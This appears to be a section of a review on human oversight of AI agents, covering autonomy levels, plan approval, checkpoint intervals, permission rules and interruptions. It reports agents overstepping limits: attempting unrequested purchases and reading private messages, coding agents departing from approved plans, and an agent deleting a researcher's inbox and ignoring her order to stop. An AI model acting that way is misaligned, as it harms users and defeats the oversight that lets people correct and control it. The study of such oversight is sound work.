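Changing levels could create a new kind of uncertainty, because the person has to know which level the agent is at as well as what it does at that level. If all four levels seem equally likely, this adds two bits of uncertainty. For example, if the doorbell rings and the agent says nothing, the person can't tell whether it is on its way to the door or hasn't noticed the bell. Airline pilots have a similar problem when an autopilot changes mode without their command.

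There is some indirect evidence that people would prefer a stable division of work. Participants wanted the agent to always deal with the doorbell so that they didn't have to think about it. One person was irritated when the agent asked them to answer the door, because they were already on their way. If the agent always answered the door but always asked about labels, it would have more freedom with the door than with labels, and the person would have no changes to keep track of.

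Adaptation doesn't have to be confusing, though. People may find it natural for an agent to ask when it is unsure. An experiment could test whether people are keeping track by pausing the game and asking them, "If the doorbell rang now, who would answer it?"

People who set an agent's level of autonomy themselves know when it has changed, but they may not bother to change it. Salikutluk and colleagues cite a study of an agent that helped people switch electricity tariffs. Half of the participants chose partial autonomy, the other half left the agent at its lowest level, and nobody chose full autonomy.

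### Approving a plan before the agent starts

An agent built on a language model can write a plan and wait for somebody to approve it. That person sees an overview of the work before it starts and can object while changes are still easy to make.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two ways of involving people in an agent's work, with 248 participants and six simulated tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. One group could edit the agent's plans, another could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The agent's original plans were correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

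One flawed plan put two currency trades in a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one trade out. Without editing, the plan failed every time, yet about 85 per cent of the people who couldn't edit it said they trusted it to give the right result. In the groups that could edit it, between 10 and 13 per cent of people got the right result, although the tutorial had explained that each step could hold only one action.

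Most people also trusted the other two flawed plans, but this was less of a mistake because one gave the right result in 78 per cent of fully automatic runs and the other in 44 per cent. He and colleagues count trust in either plan as misplaced, which overstates how gullible people were.

Editing also spoiled some good plans. In a task that involved setting alarms, the agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time when people left it alone, but only 75 per cent when they could edit its plan. Some loss is unsurprising, since edits can only make a perfect plan worse, but this drop is large.

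Approving each action helped most when the agent had a good plan but made a bad choice later. When planning a trip to Japan, for example, it usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6 per cent of the time with no human involvement and 23 per cent when people could correct its actions. Approving the plan couldn't have prevented this mistake, because the agent hadn't chosen the itinerary yet.

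Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54 per cent when people did neither and 56 per cent when they did both, a small gain for the extra effort. People who did both took longer, and the researchers paid them for ten minutes more than the estimated thirty. Involvement in planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

Involvement also didn't significantly change how understandable and predictable people said the agent was. But everyone had to judge the plan, even those who couldn't edit it, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing a plan makes people more aware than seeing none.

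The agent in this study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Newer agents probably make fewer planning mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot.

An approved plan also helps people keep track only if the agent follows it, and the coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied sometimes didn't. When an agent departs from its plan, a person who approved the plan may be just as wrong about what the agent did as someone who never saw it, but more confident.

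### Planning together

People can also help make the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four ways in which developers oversee software agents: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. When planning together, the developer and the agent first settle the goals and requirements to establish common ground. Developers do this partly because an agent working entirely alone often fills the gaps in a request wrongly.

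Suppose the agent fixing the checkout page asks whether it should also correct past orders. By answering, the developer knows what will happen to those orders, much as a player who picks a colour knows what the agent is looking for. A developer who reads a finished plan might never notice that the agent had made this choice.

This is a plausible advantage over approval, but the evidence comes from developers' accounts of their work, not from tests of what they knew. The approach also takes time at the start, some of it spent on questions that turn out not to matter. Better tools might reduce this time. AMBIPOM, a prototype described in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), lets people comment on part of a plan or reorganise the plan at a high level, so they needn't rewrite it line by line.

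### Checkpoints

At a checkpoint, the agent stops until a person has looked at the work so far. The research system in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) has checkpoints for choosing the research question, reviewing how the study will identify cause and effect, and deciding whether to publish.

The best number of checkpoints depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how long a check takes. Suppose an agent has 100 steps to do, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of an error that spoils all later work until somebody notices it. Redoing a spoiled step takes one minute, and a check takes two minutes.

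| When the person checks | Time spent checking | Expected time redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 200 minutes | 1 minute | 201 minutes |
| After every 20 steps | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Only at the end | 2 minutes | 37 minutes | 39 minutes |

If a check takes C minutes, the chance of an error at each step is p, and redoing a step takes s minutes, the best interval between checks is roughly √(2C/(ps)) steps. Here that is √(4/0.01), or 20 steps. If the agent made a quarter as many errors per step, the best interval would only double.

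The formula assumes that people catch every error when they check. If they caught only half, the best interval between checks here would be about 12 steps. But more frequent checks may make people less careful. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they worked through more permission requests.

The calculation also applies only to errors that the team can fix by redoing the work. Deleting a file or sending a payment may be impossible to undo, so it makes sense to put a checkpoint before any such action, however reliable the agent is.

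### Rules and limits

Another way to save time is to set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

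One group approved or refused each of the agent's actions. In the second group, a language model let some actions through and asked the person about the rest. The third group chose whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests | Time spent |
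|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Model screens the actions | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds |

People who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions and didn't reliably save time, because setting the rules also took time. They chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They usually agreed when the agent asked, and they had individually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

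It isn't clear why they approved more than the others did. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the assignment wasn't completely random. The difference from the group with the screening model also wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the unrequested actions may also have been welcome. Even among those who decided every action, 88 per cent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

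All three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings of how well they understood and could predict the agent didn't differ reliably. Like other self-ratings, these were a poor indicator of what people had let the agent do.

A limit works better when software enforces it without asking a person again. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs laboratory experiments. Before it starts, a scientist sees and approves its objective, its method, which samples it may use and how many injections it may make. The agent then works without further permission, but the software checks every experiment it submits against the approved limits.

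The scientist doesn't know which sample the agent will test next, but she does know which ones it can't touch. That may be enough for someone who has handed over the whole experiment, but it wouldn't be for a colleague who needs the same instrument in ten minutes and has to know when it will be free.

### Interruptions

The option to interrupt an agent takes none of a person's time until they use it, but it helps only if they notice a problem early enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Both instructions relied on the model to obey them. A stop button that cut off the agent's access to the inbox would have worked whether or not the model obeyed, but she would still have had to be watching to press it in time.

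Even a successful interruption leaves the person with work to do. If a developer stops a coding agent halfway through renaming a function in 20 files, some files will use the new name and others the old one, and the developer has to find out which. Unless the agent is doing harm, it is usually better to let it finish the current step, then stop and list what it has and hasn't changed.
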